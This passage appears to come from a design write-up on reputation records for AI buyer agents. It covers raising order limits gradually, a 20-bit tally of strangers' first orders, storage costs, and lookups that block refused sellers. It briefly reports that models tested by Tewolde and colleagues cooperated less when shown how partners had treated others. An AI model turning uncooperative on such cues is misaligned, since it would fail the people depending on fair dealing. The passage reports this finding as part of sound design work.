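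The size of the largest delivered order matters because a good record attracts bigger orders, which give the seller more to steal. *Tempting the Agent* builds its model around this tension. Forty successful deliveries of $20 orders are little evidence of what a seller would do with a $5,000 order, so the buyer should raise its limit gradually.

The buyer also needs the 20-bit tally, described earlier, of recent first orders from strangers. It contains no names, so the buyer can usually keep it after deleting the individual records.

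The record leaves out how a seller's earlier partners had treated others, because the models that Tewolde and colleagues tested cooperated less when given this information. It also leaves out the seller's own account of past orders, which belongs in the operator's log in case of a dispute.

A full row might take 100 tokens instead of 25, so 5,000 sellers would need 500,000 tokens, or about 2 megabytes in a database. Before each order, the software would look up the seller's account, company and payment address. If any of them belonged to a refused seller, it would block the payment. If they matched any other seller on record, it would show the model only that seller's row. If nothing matched, the buyer would treat the seller as a stranger and place a small order.
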